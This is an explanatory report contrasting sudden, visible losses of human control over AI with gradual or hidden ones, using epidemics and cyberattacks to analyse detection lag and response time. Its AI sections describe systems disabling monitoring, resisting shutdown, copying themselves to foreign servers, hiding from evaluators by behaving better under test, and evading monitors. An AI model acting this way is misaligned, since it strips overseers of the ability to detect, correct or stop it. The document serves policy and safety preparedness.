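# Noisy and quiet loss of control of AI, and the capacity to respond to each

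## What makes a loss of control noisy or quiet

Loss of control of artificial intelligence (AI) occurs when AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain control only at very great cost, or not at all. This definition follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which traces the worry back to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. According to Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of the safety organisation Apollo Research, California now requires AI developers to report loss-of-control incidents, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires them to assess the risk.

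People could lose control of AI in very different ways. An AI system might attack a power grid, and millions of people would know within minutes that something was wrong. Or companies, ministries and armies might hand decisions to AI one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until they could no longer take them back. Governments have emergency services and security agencies to deal with the attack. It is much less clear that any institution would notice the handover, work out why it was happening and act in time.

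### What counts as losing control

Under the definition, the system has to be outside *anyone's* control, so a stolen model that the thief still directs does not count. Regaining control also has to be "either extremely costly or impossible", which excludes a chatbot that threatens a user if its developer can correct it. Smaller lapses of that sort are control incidents.

Researchers also distinguish active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, for instance by disabling their monitoring software or resisting shutdown, from passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. A House of Lords Library briefing for a January 2026 debate gives the usual reasons people stop: AI decisions are too fast or too opaque to check, staff trust them too readily, or firms automate more than they can supervise because their competitors do.

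Research has concentrated on active loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the passive kind in a footnote and covers similar scenarios only in part, in a section on human autonomy. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 empirical studies and excluded passive loss of control. It judged loss of control "weakly plausible", a grade for the strength of the evidence rather than a probability, based on systems released up to mid-2025. Stix and colleagues excluded human disempowerment because they found it too uncertain for their method. A review may therefore find little evidence of a slow, passive loss of control simply because it was outside the review's scope.

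Experts also disagree on the definition of loss of control. The 2025 edition of the international report required "no clear path to regaining control"; the 2026 edition also includes cases where a path exists at extreme cost. The European code, as Stix and colleagues read it, does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is much broader and includes a system that behaves contrary to its operators' instructions. Stix and colleagues instead propose three degrees: deviation, which is easy to contain; bounded loss of control, which does great damage and is hard but possible to contain; and strict loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. They worry that without a scale like this, officials will raise alarms over minor events and people will stop believing warnings about serious ones.

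In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic objection that most writers on the subject never define control. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. For example, a court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence can no longer do its job, even though no machine has taken it over. Control also exists at different levels, so a company may lose control of its software agents while the country around it keeps control of its economy. This account helps explain how a loss of control builds up long before it meets the international report's definition. But it is a poor guide to emergency planning, because it puts the overwhelmed court and the end of human civilisation in the same category, and no government could respond to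 both in the same way.

### Speed and visibility

"Noisy" and "quiet" are descriptive words here, not settled terms in the literature. A noisy loss of control is one whose effects are quickly obvious to people outside the organisation where it began. A quiet loss of control produces no event that most people would recognise as an emergency, because it is hidden, gradual or both. Benjamin Boudreaux, a policy researcher at the US research organisation RAND, describes something close to it in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He writes that people might lose their agency without any "clear, dramatic moment", and that the loss might feel like a convenience.

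The nearest earlier contrast is between two scenarios in *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In the one he calls going out "with a whimper", AI becomes very good at goals that people can measure over short periods and lags behind on goals they cannot. For example, a police force can train a system to reduce reported crime, which is easier to measure than whether crime is actually being prevented. In time, the system lowers the figures by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. The same thing happens in companies and legislatures. People do get richer for a while, informed observers disagree about whether things are going well, and any country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily. Most people may never agree that something has gone wrong.

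In the "bang" scenario, training happens to produce systems that seek influence, because behaving well in training is a good way to gain influence. They make themselves useful until society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack then causes a few systems to fail, others follow, and the destruction is obvious to everyone.

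Christiano's distinction between a whimper and a bang only roughly matches the one between quiet and noisy. The bang follows a long period in which the dangerous systems look harmless. He also describes bloodless versions of it, in which military leaders issue an order one day and find that the automated forces ignore it. He doubts that societies would pay for prevention before a clear warning shot, meaning a harmful but survivable incident that reveals a larger danger. He points out that if engineers are good at fixing small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to serve as warnings.

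Other writers classify loss of control by speed. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks. But speed and visibility can vary independently, as four hypothetical cases show.

| | Visible to outsiders | Hidden from outsiders |
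|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | Automated power, banking and transport systems fail one after another within hours, and their operators cannot take them back | A model copies itself overnight to rented servers abroad and runs there without drawing attention |
| **Gradual** | Employers replace staff with AI year after year, official statistics record every step, and in the end nobody has the skills to take the work back | AI advisers shape more and more of a ministry's decisions while the officials who sign them believe they are still in charge |

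Only the sudden and visible case is noisy. The gradual and visible case is quiet because governments can see a trend in public statistics and still be unsure when to act, or whether to. Current labour data illustrate this uncertainty, though they don't amount to a loss of control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several studies have found falling employment among early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, while studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on employment overall.

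Sorting losses of control by cause can hide these differences. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides recoverable losses into adversarial ones, where an AI system intends to undermine human control, and accidental ones. The accidental group includes trading or energy systems that spiral faster than anyone can supervise them, as well as gradual disempowerment, the step-by-step loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. He recommends circuit-breakers for the whole group, meaning automatic stops like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. These suit runaway trading systems well, but a slow loss of influence has no comparable moment to trip a breaker unless somebody has chosen a measurable limit beforehand.

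### Who is watching

Visibility also depends on the observer. If a model copies itself to outside servers, a security engineer at the company may see it in the logs within minutes, while the regulator, the owner of the servers and the government may know nothing for weeks. The definition of noisy refers to outsiders because only they can take certain steps, such as ordering other companies to disconnect.

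Outsiders can also sense a problem before the people in charge do. In Christiano's whimper scenario, much of the public has a vague sense that something is wrong while elites are still debating whether it is. The AI system may also affect what an observer sees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now regularly recognise when a prompt is part of a test, so evaluators may see better behaviour than users will. Uuk and colleagues warn that in the most severe cases, people may be unable to detect an incident after release, trace it to its source or recover from it. They still recommend monitoring, alongside other measures.

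The period that matters for a response is the detection lag, the time from when a problem starts to when someone able to act recognizes it. If an engineer notices that a model has been copied but has no authority to shut anything down, the lag continues until someone with that authority finds out.

### The time a response needs

Response capacity is the ability to detect a problem, identify its cause, decide what to do, contain the problem and recover from it before it becomes irreversible. Gruetzemacher uses a similar sequence (detection, verification, containment, neutralisation of the threat, recovery), which he matches to the standard US guidance on computer security incidents. He does not list the decision as a separate stage, but it should be one because the drastic measures he considers, such as shutting down networks or power supplies, would need authority at the highest level of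 government. Many organisations set an escalation threshold for such decisions, which is an agreed level of evidence or harm at which they refer a matter to a higher authority or start an emergency plan.

Noise helps mainly with detection and much less with attribution, which means establishing who or what caused an event. Christiano expects that the immediate effects of his "bang" scenario might be hard to tell from an ordinary breakdown of complex systems or a conflict between people. If the power went out, for example, everyone would notice, but investigators could still spend days arguing about the cause.

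A response succeeds if it is complete before the point of no return, the moment after which no available action restores human control. Counting from the start of the problem:

*time to detect + time to identify the cause + time to decide + time to act < time to the point of no return*

The sum excludes recovery because repairs can continue once control is secure. The time to act must include both containing and removing the threat because, as Gruetzemacher observes, lifting containment too early puts everyone back where they started. The stages can overlap, since an automatic cut-off can act before anyone knows the cause. For losses of control that unfold faster than people can make decisions, such a cut-off may be the only measure fast enough. The right-hand side is harder to handle because nobody is likely to know its value in advance.

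Even when a loss of control is noisy enough for people to detect it and choose a drastic remedy, the remedy can take too long. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, an online essay, describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which an AI system conspicuously went rogue. The players, who included current and former officials, responded by unplugging servers across the world. Locking everything down took a few months. By then a very capable system was hiding on a handful of computers, and the players largely agreed that they had lost. This was one game, and its outcome depended on the players' own judgement of what such a system could do, so it is weak evidence of how likely that outcome is.

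Two invented examples illustrate the condition with numbers. In the noisy one, an AI system spreads through hospital networks, and after 10 days there will be too many copies to remove. Hospitals report the failures within 1 day. Investigators need 4 days to establish that an AI system is responsible rather than a criminal gang, ministers take 3 days to agree to disconnect the networks, and technicians take 1 day to disconnect them. The total is 1 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 9 days, so the response succeeds with a day to spare. Finding the cause and agreeing on a response take seven of the nine days. If the investigation took two days longer, the total would be 11 days and the response would fail, even though everybody had known about the emergency since the first day.

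In the quiet example, AI starts by making 1% of a country's key decisions, and its share doubles every year. At 64% the change is irreversible, because too few people are left who could do the work. Any reform takes three years after someone in authority recognises the problem.

| Year | AI's share of key decisions | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 6 |
| 1 | 2% | 5 |
| 2 | 4% | 4 |
| 3 | 8% | 3 |
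| 4 | 16% | 2 |
| 5 | 32% | 1 |
| 6 | 64% | 0 |

If the government notices at 16%, in year 4, it has two years for a three-year reform and fails. If it notices at 8%, in year 3, it has exactly three years, so the reform would finish just as the change became irreversible. That is still too late, so a safe response has to begin earlier. By year 3, half the available time has gone, although AI's share is only an eighth of the level that makes the change permanent. An escalation threshold of 10%, which might seem cautious, would also be too late, because the share would reach it after about 3.3 years, leaving only 2.7 for the reform.

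Each extra year that a reform takes halves the share at which it has to start. A three-year reform has to start before the share reaches 8%, and a four-year reform before it reaches 4%. At those levels, an official who called for emergency measures would have little damage to point to and would risk being accused of crying wolf, as Stix and colleagues describe. If the reform took only two years, the government could wait until just before the share reached 16%.

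## COVID-19 and HIV: a fast epidemic and a silent one

Epidemics provide dated records of both noisy and quiet emergencies. Doctors in Wuhan noticed COVID-19 within weeks of the earliest known cases, and a month later it was known worldwide. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, spread among people for about sixty years before anyone described the disease. Most of the delay in responding to HIV came before anyone noticed it, whereas most governments lost time on COVID-19 after the alarm, while they decided whether to act.

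### COVID-19: an early alarm and a slow response

In *COVID-19* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international inquiry, reconstructed the first months of the pandemic. The earliest patients in its chronology entered hospital in Wuhan from 16 December 2019. On 24 December, doctors treating a pneumonia patient who was not responding sent a sample to a private laboratory. On 30 December the city's health commission alerted its hospitals, and a business news site reported the alert the next morning. The World Health Organization (WHO) learned of the outbreak that day by three routes: an inquiry from Taiwan's disease control centre, a surveillance system that picked up a machine translation of the news story, and its own office in China, which had read a public bulletin.

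Scientists found the cause just as quickly. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome by 2 January. WHO alerted every government on 5 January, and a full sequence was public on 11 January.

It was still unclear whether the virus passed from person to person, though there had been hints in December. One woman who fell ill had been to the seafood market that officials suspected as the source. Her husband and son had not, but their chest scans showed similar patterns. Chinese experts did not publicly confirm human-to-human transmission until 20 January, three days before Wuhan went into lockdown. WHO had mentioned the possibility, but it based its advice to countries on the balance of existing evidence. The panel thinks WHO could have told countries to assume transmission until the evidence showed otherwise, because a respiratory virus keeps spreading while experts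 wait for proof.

WHO also has a formal escalation threshold, the "public health emergency of international concern". Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on outbreaks, an event potentially qualifies if it meets two of four conditions: serious impact on health, an unusual or unexpected nature, a significant risk of international spread, and a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. A committee of experts advises the director-general, who decides whether to declare an emergency. The committee was split when it met on 22–23 January. It met again a week later, and the director-general declared the emergency on 30 January, when there were 98 cases outside China. The panel thought the outbreak probably met the criteria at the time of the first meeting.

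This was the highest alert WHO could issue, and most governments did little. On 11 March, 41 days later, WHO called the outbreak a pandemic, a term the regulations did not define. By then there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries. Many governments took concerted action only at this point. It is hard to tell whether the word prompted them to act, since hospitals in many places were already filling up.

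The panel calls February 2020 "a lost month", though it admits that it is judging with hindsight. It says governments failed to act because they did not grasp the threat or know how to respond, and because "wait and see" seemed to have fewer downsides than acting while the severity was uncertain. Countries at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan, so they were likely to miss local spread. Delay also made some measures unworkable. Contact tracing did well where countries started it early and did it thoroughly, but countries that started once the virus was widespread often had to give it up.

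### HIV: sixty years without an alarm

Researchers date the start of the HIV epidemic by counting the genetic differences between samples of the virus and using its mutation rate to calculate when the samples last had a common ancestor. *Newly Discovered Archival Data Show Coincidence* (Sousa, Havik and colleagues, 2021) lists four recent estimates for the pandemic strain. The central dates fall between 1906 and 1920, with margins of error that stretch from 1884 to 1930. A chimpanzee virus had crossed into people in south-eastern Cameroon, and the epidemic very probably began in what is now Kinshasa. The two oldest HIV sequences, from 1959 and 1960, also come from Kinshasa. They are only 88% identical, according to *Next-Generation Sequencing Reveals Continued Circulation of Rare HIV-1 Subtypes* (2026), so the virus had already been spreading and changing for a long time.

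Worobey, Watts and colleagues (2016) estimate in *1970s and ‘Patient 0’ HIV-1 genomes illuminate early HIV/AIDS history* that the virus reached New York around 1971. They recovered viral genes from stored blood that hepatitis researchers had taken from gay and bisexual men. About 6.6% of the New York samples from 1978–79 contained HIV antibodies, as did 3.7% of the San Francisco samples from 1978. These men were at unusually high risk, so the figures don't represent the whole population, but the virus was already common among them years before doctors named the disease.

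HIV could spread unnoticed because infected people usually feel well for years. Without treatment, AIDS typically takes eight to ten years to develop, and a person can infect others throughout that time. Worobey and colleagues estimated that the US epidemic was doubling every 0.86 years. Suppose, for simplicity, that infections double every year and everyone falls ill exactly ten years after infection. Infections have then doubled ten times since today's patients caught the virus, so for every person who has fallen ill, about 1,000 people have the virus (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

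In reality some people fell ill sooner. Investigators later learned of a man whose symptoms began in January 1975. But early cases looked like unrelated rare illnesses, a pneumonia in one patient and a skin cancer in another.

On 5 June 1981, the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) published the first report, *Pneumocystis Pneumonia*. It described five young men in three Los Angeles hospitals with a pneumonia that almost never occurs in people with healthy immune systems. James Curran, who led the agency's task force on the disease, explained in a 1996 note that the five cases got so much attention partly because CDC scientists already knew of similar patients in New York. CDC was the only supplier of an unlicensed drug for this pneumonia, and the employee who handled requests for it had told the scientists about those patients, although the drug-supply office was not set up to look for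 epidemics.

After that, officials acted before they knew the cause. CDC formed its task force in July 1981, and by the end of 1982 the pattern of cases pointed strongly to something that spread through sex and blood. In March 1983, US health officials advised people at increased risk not to donate blood or plasma, and warned against sexual contact with anyone who had or might have AIDS. The papers that identified the virus appeared in 1983 and 1984. NIH's *First detection and screening of the HIV virus* recounts that health workers still could not screen blood products without a test. US regulators approved the first commercial test on 2 March 1985, according to the White House's *The HIV Test at 30* (2015). By 1996 screening had almost ended transmission through blood in the United States, but 343,000 people there had died of AIDS.

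The long delay before symptoms also misled investigators. In the early 1980s they linked 40 patients in ten US cities through sexual contact, which helped to show how the disease spread. But they estimated that symptoms appeared 10.5 months after infection on average, when the true figure was close to ten years. Their diagram of the links therefore almost certainly showed contacts the men had made years after they were infected. One man near the centre, who had given investigators far more names than most other patients had, was labelled "O", for "outside California". Others misread the letter as a zero, and "Patient Zero" became famous as the man who brought AIDS to America. Worobey and colleagues later sequenced his virus and found that it was typical of US strains of the time, with no sign that he was the source.

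| Stage | COVID-19 | HIV |
|---|---|---|
| First spread | By December 2019, possibly earlier | About 1906–1920 in central Africa; about 1971 in the United States |
| First notice | Late December 2019 | First half of 1981 |
| Authorities alerted | WHO on 31 December 2019; emergency declaration on 30 January 2020 | CDC report in June 1981; task force in July |
| Cause identified | Early January 2020 | 1983–1984 |
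| Effective action | Wuhan lockdown on 23 January; many other countries in March 2020 | Advice on sex and blood donation in March 1983; blood test in March 1985 |

Better technology explains some of the difference, since nobody in 1981 could sequence a new virus in a few days. But faster sequencing would not have helped in the 1970s unless someone had thought to look for a new virus.

### Wildfire and stealth pandemics

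*Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023), a defence plan co-written by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology biologist Kevin Esvelt, uses a similar contrast. It describes two kinds of pandemic that could make a society collapse. A "wildfire" pandemic is so contagious and visibly deadly that the people who provide food, water, power and policing die or refuse to go to work. The paper's threshold is a disease that kills more than 20% of patients and that each patient passes to more than 5.5 others in a population with no immunity. A "stealth" pandemic spreads with mild symptoms or none and does its damage years later, when most people have already caught it.

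COVID-19 and HIV are only weak versions of wildfire and stealth pandemics. COVID-19 killed far too few of the people it infected to count as a wildfire pandemic, and HIV spreads too slowly to count as a stealth one. Gopal and colleagues think either kind is very unlikely to arise naturally, and worry more about weapons programmes and terrorists.

In a wildfire pandemic, everyone would know there was an emergency, and the hard part would be keeping essential services running. Vaccines would probably come too late. The US goal is to make them widely available within 130 days of sequencing a new pathogen, but the Omicron variant of COVID-19 infected about half of all Europeans within 100 days. Gopal and colleagues therefore want governments to stockpile protective equipment that filters nearly all infectious particles and that people can wear through long shifts. They also want governments to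 keep up-to-date lists of the workers who need it first. Everyone else could stay at home until there was enough equipment for them.

A stealth pandemic calls for an alarm that works before anyone is ill. The proposed system would sequence the genetic material in sewage from aircraft and travel hubs and look for anything that is becoming exponentially more common. This works for unknown pathogens too, because anything that causes a pandemic has to multiply. But something that is spreading may be harmless, so a network of scientists and doctors would assess a suspicious sequence within days and tell governments and the public what they thought. Their job would be easiest if the genome showed obvious signs of engineering, as the proposal predicts it would. HIV had no such signs. In the 1970s it would have belonged to the proposal's hardest category, an unusual pathogen with few symptoms, for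 which it predicts no consensus among the experts.

Gopal and colleagues doubt that elected politicians would act even if the experts agreed. Nobody would be in hospital yet, the measures would be expensive and divisive, and the disaster would arrive after those politicians had left office. Where public trust is low, Gopal and colleagues suggest spending more on protection that works whether or not people believe in the threat, such as ventilation and germicidal lights in public buildings. Protective equipment would help in both kinds of pandemic, but in a stealth pandemic it would help only if people knew about the threat and took it seriously enough to wear the equipment.

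### Whether preparedness scores predicted performance

In October 2019, just before the pandemic, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first among 195 countries. It scored each country on how well it could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on its health system, compliance with international norms and general vulnerability.

In early comparisons, countries' scores on the Global Health Security Index matched their COVID-19 results poorly. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (2020) compared members of the OECD, mostly rich countries, on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests, and found that the index had overrated some high-scoring countries and underrated some lower-scoring ones. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (2021) noted that Jamaica and Fiji ranked among the least prepared but had virtually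 eliminated COVID-19, while the United States and the United Kingdom were among the worst hit. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published tests of the index by 2022 had found that it failed, and many had found higher death rates in countries with better scores.

Part of the explanation is that many countries undercounted their dead. A country with few laboratories records few COVID-19 deaths, so it appears to have done well. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) found that better-prepared countries recorded infections and deaths more completely. It cites estimates that countries detected only 7% of infections worldwide and that true deaths were at least three times the reported number. Errors that large could make good preparation look harmful. Researchers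 can avoid much of the problem by using excess mortality, the number of deaths above the normal level, because it doesn't depend on a diagnosis.

Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that the relationship between index scores and death rates reversed over time in the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early on, higher scores went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, as one would expect if preparation helped. Goldschmidt also found a better correlation with excess mortality. A sample this small cannot explain the reversal. Vaccines may be one reason, since they became available in rich countries about a year into the pandemic and well-organised health systems could deliver them faster. If so, the index was a better guide to how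 well countries would recover than to how early they would act.

The Independent Panel said the scores failed because they left out or underweighted political leadership, trust in government and the ability to respond quickly. The United States, which ranked first overall, had scored zero for public confidence in its government. Several Asian countries had set up clear chains of command after the SARS epidemic of 2003, and they acted early in 2020. Laboratories and hospitals probably save lives, as the corrected figures suggest, but their number does not predict whether ministers will act in time. The panel recommends regular drills to find where coordination and decision-making may fail.

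### The international rules since 2020

The panel judged that the International Health Regulations of 2005 constrained rapid action more than they helped it. WHO's member states amended the regulations in June 2024, and the amendments took effect in September 2025, although the United States had rejected them. The amendments add a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", but WHO still cannot order a government to act. The new level may prevent some of the confusion of early 2020, when many people did not realise that WHO had already issued its highest alert.

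Member states also adopted a new treaty, the WHO Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025, according to WHO. It is not yet in force, because countries cannot ratify it until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens, their genetic sequences and the vaccines, tests and treatments that result. In October 2026, Ramakrishnan reported in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that negotiators still disagreed about what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and what countries must do when they detect one. A few delegations said there was no reason to rush. In November 2026, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gave May 2027 as the target for the annex, more than seven years after the alert in Wuhan.

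The annex could help vaccines and tests reach more countries sooner. It would have done little to prevent the hesitation of February 2020, because scientists had published the virus's genome weeks earlier.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Viruses evolve, and Omicron eventually overcame even China's lockdowns, but a virus can't read a response plan and prepare for it the way a capable AI system might. This difference weakens the most promising defence against a stealth pandemic, which is to search for anything that multiplies. Gopal and colleagues already worry that a skilled human adversary could work out which genetic signatures a simpler monitoring system looks for and design a pathogen without them. An AI system could avoid monitoring in a similar way, and it may not need to multiply much, since a handful of computers was enough in the Washington scenario exercise.

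HIV became easier to fight once scientists had isolated it, because laboratories could then test donated blood. Investigators looking for a stolen or escaped AI model might also have something specific to look for, such as a file they can recognise. But when a ministry gradually hands over its decisions to AI, there is no single thing to isolate. Heavy use of AI advice could mean that the ministry is well run or that its officials no longer control it, and no existing test can distinguish the two.

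People also depend on AI in a way that nobody depends on a virus. Lockdowns were expensive, but no hospital or company needed the coronavirus to operate. An AI system that officials want to switch off might be managing the payroll, power supply or communications they need for the response, and the firms and workers who rely on it would have good reasons to object. While AIDS eventually made people so ill that doctors had to notice, growing dependence on AI could keep feeling useful until people could no longer reverse it.

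## Colonial Pipeline and SolarWinds: cyberattacks that announce themselves and those that hide

People who break into computer networks often hide deliberately, and some choose when their victims find out. The criminals who attacked Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 left a note because they wanted a ransom. The Russian spies behind the SolarWinds compromise wanted information, and they collected it from their victims' systems for months before anyone noticed.

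### Colonial Pipeline: a shutdown before the facts were known

Colonial's 5,500 miles of pipeline carry nearly half the fuel the US East Coast consumes. The company's chief executive gave Congress a timeline of the attack in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* (Blount, 2021). Just before 5:00 a.m. on Friday 7 May, an employee found a ransom note on the office network. A criminal group called DarkSide had encrypted company systems and wanted money for the key. The employee told the control centre supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. Staff began it at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that the whole pipeline had stopped.

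The decision took less than an hour, and when it was made, nobody at Colonial knew how the attackers had got in or how far they had gone. The company feared that the malicious software had spread, or would spread, from the office network to the one that runs the pipeline. The supervisor could act on that fear at once because Colonial gives every employee the authority to stop work when the safety of its systems is in doubt.

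The company called the FBI that morning and within hours had arranged to brief the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US civilian networks. The Department of Energy led the federal response. Blount found a single point of contact so useful that he urged Congress to provide one in future attacks. He decided on 7 May to pay the criminals, and the company paid the next day, according to CBS News (2021). Tucker and Fox (2021), in *Colonial Pipeline CEO will testify before the Senate on ransomware hack*, put the ransom at $4.4 million, most of which the Justice Department later recovered.

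The company began to bring all its lines back on the evening of 12 May. By then petrol prices had jumped, drivers were panic-buying and some places had run short, according to Reuters' *Cyber defenses compromised ahead of hack*. Colonial's own decision to shut down the pipeline was the immediate cause of the shortage. Fortune (2021) reported that Blount defended the decision to senators by saying he had feared far worse. He may have been right, but when a precaution works, there is little evidence that it was necessary. According to the news service PubKGroup, he declined to speculate about what would have happened without the shutdown.

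Even this attack had a quiet phase, between the break-in and the ransom note. Blount gave no date for the break-in. A month after the attack, investigators believed the attackers had entered through an old remote-access profile that Colonial had not meant to keep in use, but they still did not know how the attackers had obtained the credentials.

### SolarWinds: 22 months before discovery

SolarWinds is a Texas company whose Orion software helps organisations monitor and manage their networks. According to *Federal Response to SolarWinds and Microsoft Exchange Incidents* (2022), a study by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, intruders broke into the company as early as January 2019. They first inserted test code into Orion. In February 2020 they added malicious code to a file that SolarWinds unknowingly sent out in its ordinary software updates. Customers could download the altered updates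 from late March to early June.

Once a customer had installed the update, the malicious code did nothing for about two weeks, to avoid detection. Then it collected information about the customer's systems and sent it to the intruders, who decided whether to go further and usually didn't. SolarWinds estimated that nearly 18,000 customers could have received an altered update but that the intruders had exploited fewer than 100. Nine of the victims were federal agencies. Exploiting so few customers probably helped the intruders stay hidden, because every additional network they entered was another chance to be spotted.

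FireEye, a private cybersecurity firm and one of the victims, was the first to find evidence of the campaign, in November 2020. This was about 22 months after the first break-in and about eight months after the altered updates became available. Neither SolarWinds nor any of the nine agencies had raised the alarm.

The government moved quickly after that. On 13 December CISA ordered federal agencies to disconnect or power down the affected versions of Orion. Three days later CISA, the FBI and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence announced a joint group to run the response. On 5 January 2021 they said the intruders were probably Russian, and the government later named Russia's foreign intelligence service. As at Colonial, the order to disconnect came before attribution. Officials could issue it once they knew which software was dangerous.

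Finding out what the intruders had done took much longer. Some agencies kept network activity records for 90 or 180 days, and others kept none, so evidence from early 2020 may no longer have existed. Six of the 23 civilian agencies that reported to CISA could not produce enough data to determine what had happened on their networks. Officials also told GAO that secrecy rules made sharing information slow and difficult. Several agencies still had work to finish in June 2021. GAO warned the following January that the intruders might have kept undetected access, and that they could have used their original access for something far more destructive than spying. The late detection delayed the start of the response and also slowed its later stages, because records that investigators needed had disappeared.

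### Volt Typhoon: a hidden intrusion that could become an emergency

In February 2024 the United States and three international partners warned that the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon had broken into US infrastructure. Its targets included communications, energy, transport and water systems, according to iTnews' *Chinese attackers camped on US networks for five years*. The group had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years.

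The group was hard to notice because it used valid accounts and tools already on its victims' systems, a technique called living off the land. *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*, the Australian Cyber Security Centre's copy of the warning, attributes the group's long access to this technique combined with its careful security. Antivirus software looks for programs that should not be there, so it is much less help against an intruder who logs in as an employee and uses the same tools.

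The US agencies assessed that the group was preparing for disruptive or destructive attacks in the event of a major crisis or conflict with the United States, and CISA (2024) repeated this assessment that March. Axios' *China had "persistent" access to U.S. critical infrastructure* (2024) called this a sharp escalation from the usual theft of state secrets. The assessment is a judgement about intentions, and outsiders can't check the intelligence behind it. But if it is correct, the attackers would decide when the intrusion became noisy, and they would probably choose a time when the government was already busy with a war.

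By then, officials would detect the problem immediately but have very little time to do anything else. The useful time to respond is the quiet period, when the intruders have access but have not used it. Officials used some of that time, since the United States had announced that it had disrupted one of the group's operations days before the February warning. But this did not end the practice, and in August 2025 CISA (2025) and its partners described another set of Chinese state-sponsored intruders, who were keeping long-term access to networks around the world.

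### How long intruders go unnoticed

Security companies measure detection lag as dwell time, the number of days an intruder is inside a network before being detected. The best-known figures come from Mandiant, the Google-owned security firm that Colonial hired after it was attacked. Mandiant's latest annual report, *M-Trends 2026*, covers the firm's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025.

| Who raised the alarm | Share of all cases | Median dwell time | Share of ransomware cases | Median dwell time, ransomware |
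|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim | 52% | 9 days | 41% | 12 days |
| An outsider, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 25 or 26 days | 15% | 8 days |
| The attacker | 14% | 7 days | 44% | 5 days |
| All cases | 100% | 14 days | 100% | 9 days |

(Mandiant gives the outsiders' figure as 25 days in one place and 26 in another.)

Ransomware shortens dwell times because the attackers have to reveal themselves to get paid. When a ransom note is what alerts the victim, the dwell time measures how long the attackers needed to prepare, not how alert the victim was. Ransomware was involved in only 13% of the cases, so it can lower the overall median only slightly. Its effect is clearest among the longest intrusions. No ransomware attack in the 2025 data went undetected for more than a year, but 7% of the other intrusions did.

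Criminals aim for immediate impact, while spies aim to stay as long as possible, according to the head of Mandiant's consulting arm (Kutscher, 2026, in *M-Trends 2026*). Espionage went undetected for a median of 122 days, as did North Koreans who got jobs as remote IT workers under false or stolen identities and had reason to look like ordinary employees. Cases involving one especially stealthy type of malware averaged 393 days, according to the short edition, *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026). Many organisations delete their network records after 90 days, so a victim that discovers such an intruder after a year has usually lost any record of how the intruder got in, as some agencies had after SolarWinds.

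All these figures leave out intrusions that nobody has found, which can make detection look much faster than it is. Suppose that intruders break into nine networks. The victims find five of them, after 3, 7, 14, 30 and 120 days, and the other four are still hidden a year later. The published median, based on the five known cases, would be 14 days, but the median for all nine is 120 days. Nobody can correct Mandiant's figures this way, because the number of hidden intrusions is unknown. The firm also sees only the cases it investigates, which are not a random sample.

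For the same reason, a rising median can be good news. The overall median rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025, which Mandiant attributes largely to long-term espionage and the North Korean workers. Intruders may have become better at hiding, or investigators may have found more of those who were already hiding. The median was 416 days in 2011, and a fall that large probably reflects real improvement. But the statistics leave out undetected intrusions, so they would have missed Volt Typhoon during the years when it was most successful at hiding.

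### The outages of November 2026

Colonial's employees knew they were under attack because they found a ransom note, but most visible failures come without one. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, describes a series of outages at large organisations between 11 and 17 November 2026.

| Date | Organisation | What failed | Stated cause |
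|---|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft | Email and other workplace tools worldwide | In part, a failed server upgrade, which the company later linked to a hidden defect in a network fix |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration | Air traffic: the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years, at over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Departing flights | An outage in its own systems |
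| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which were late | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Sign-ins on its website and app | A "technical issue" |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance |

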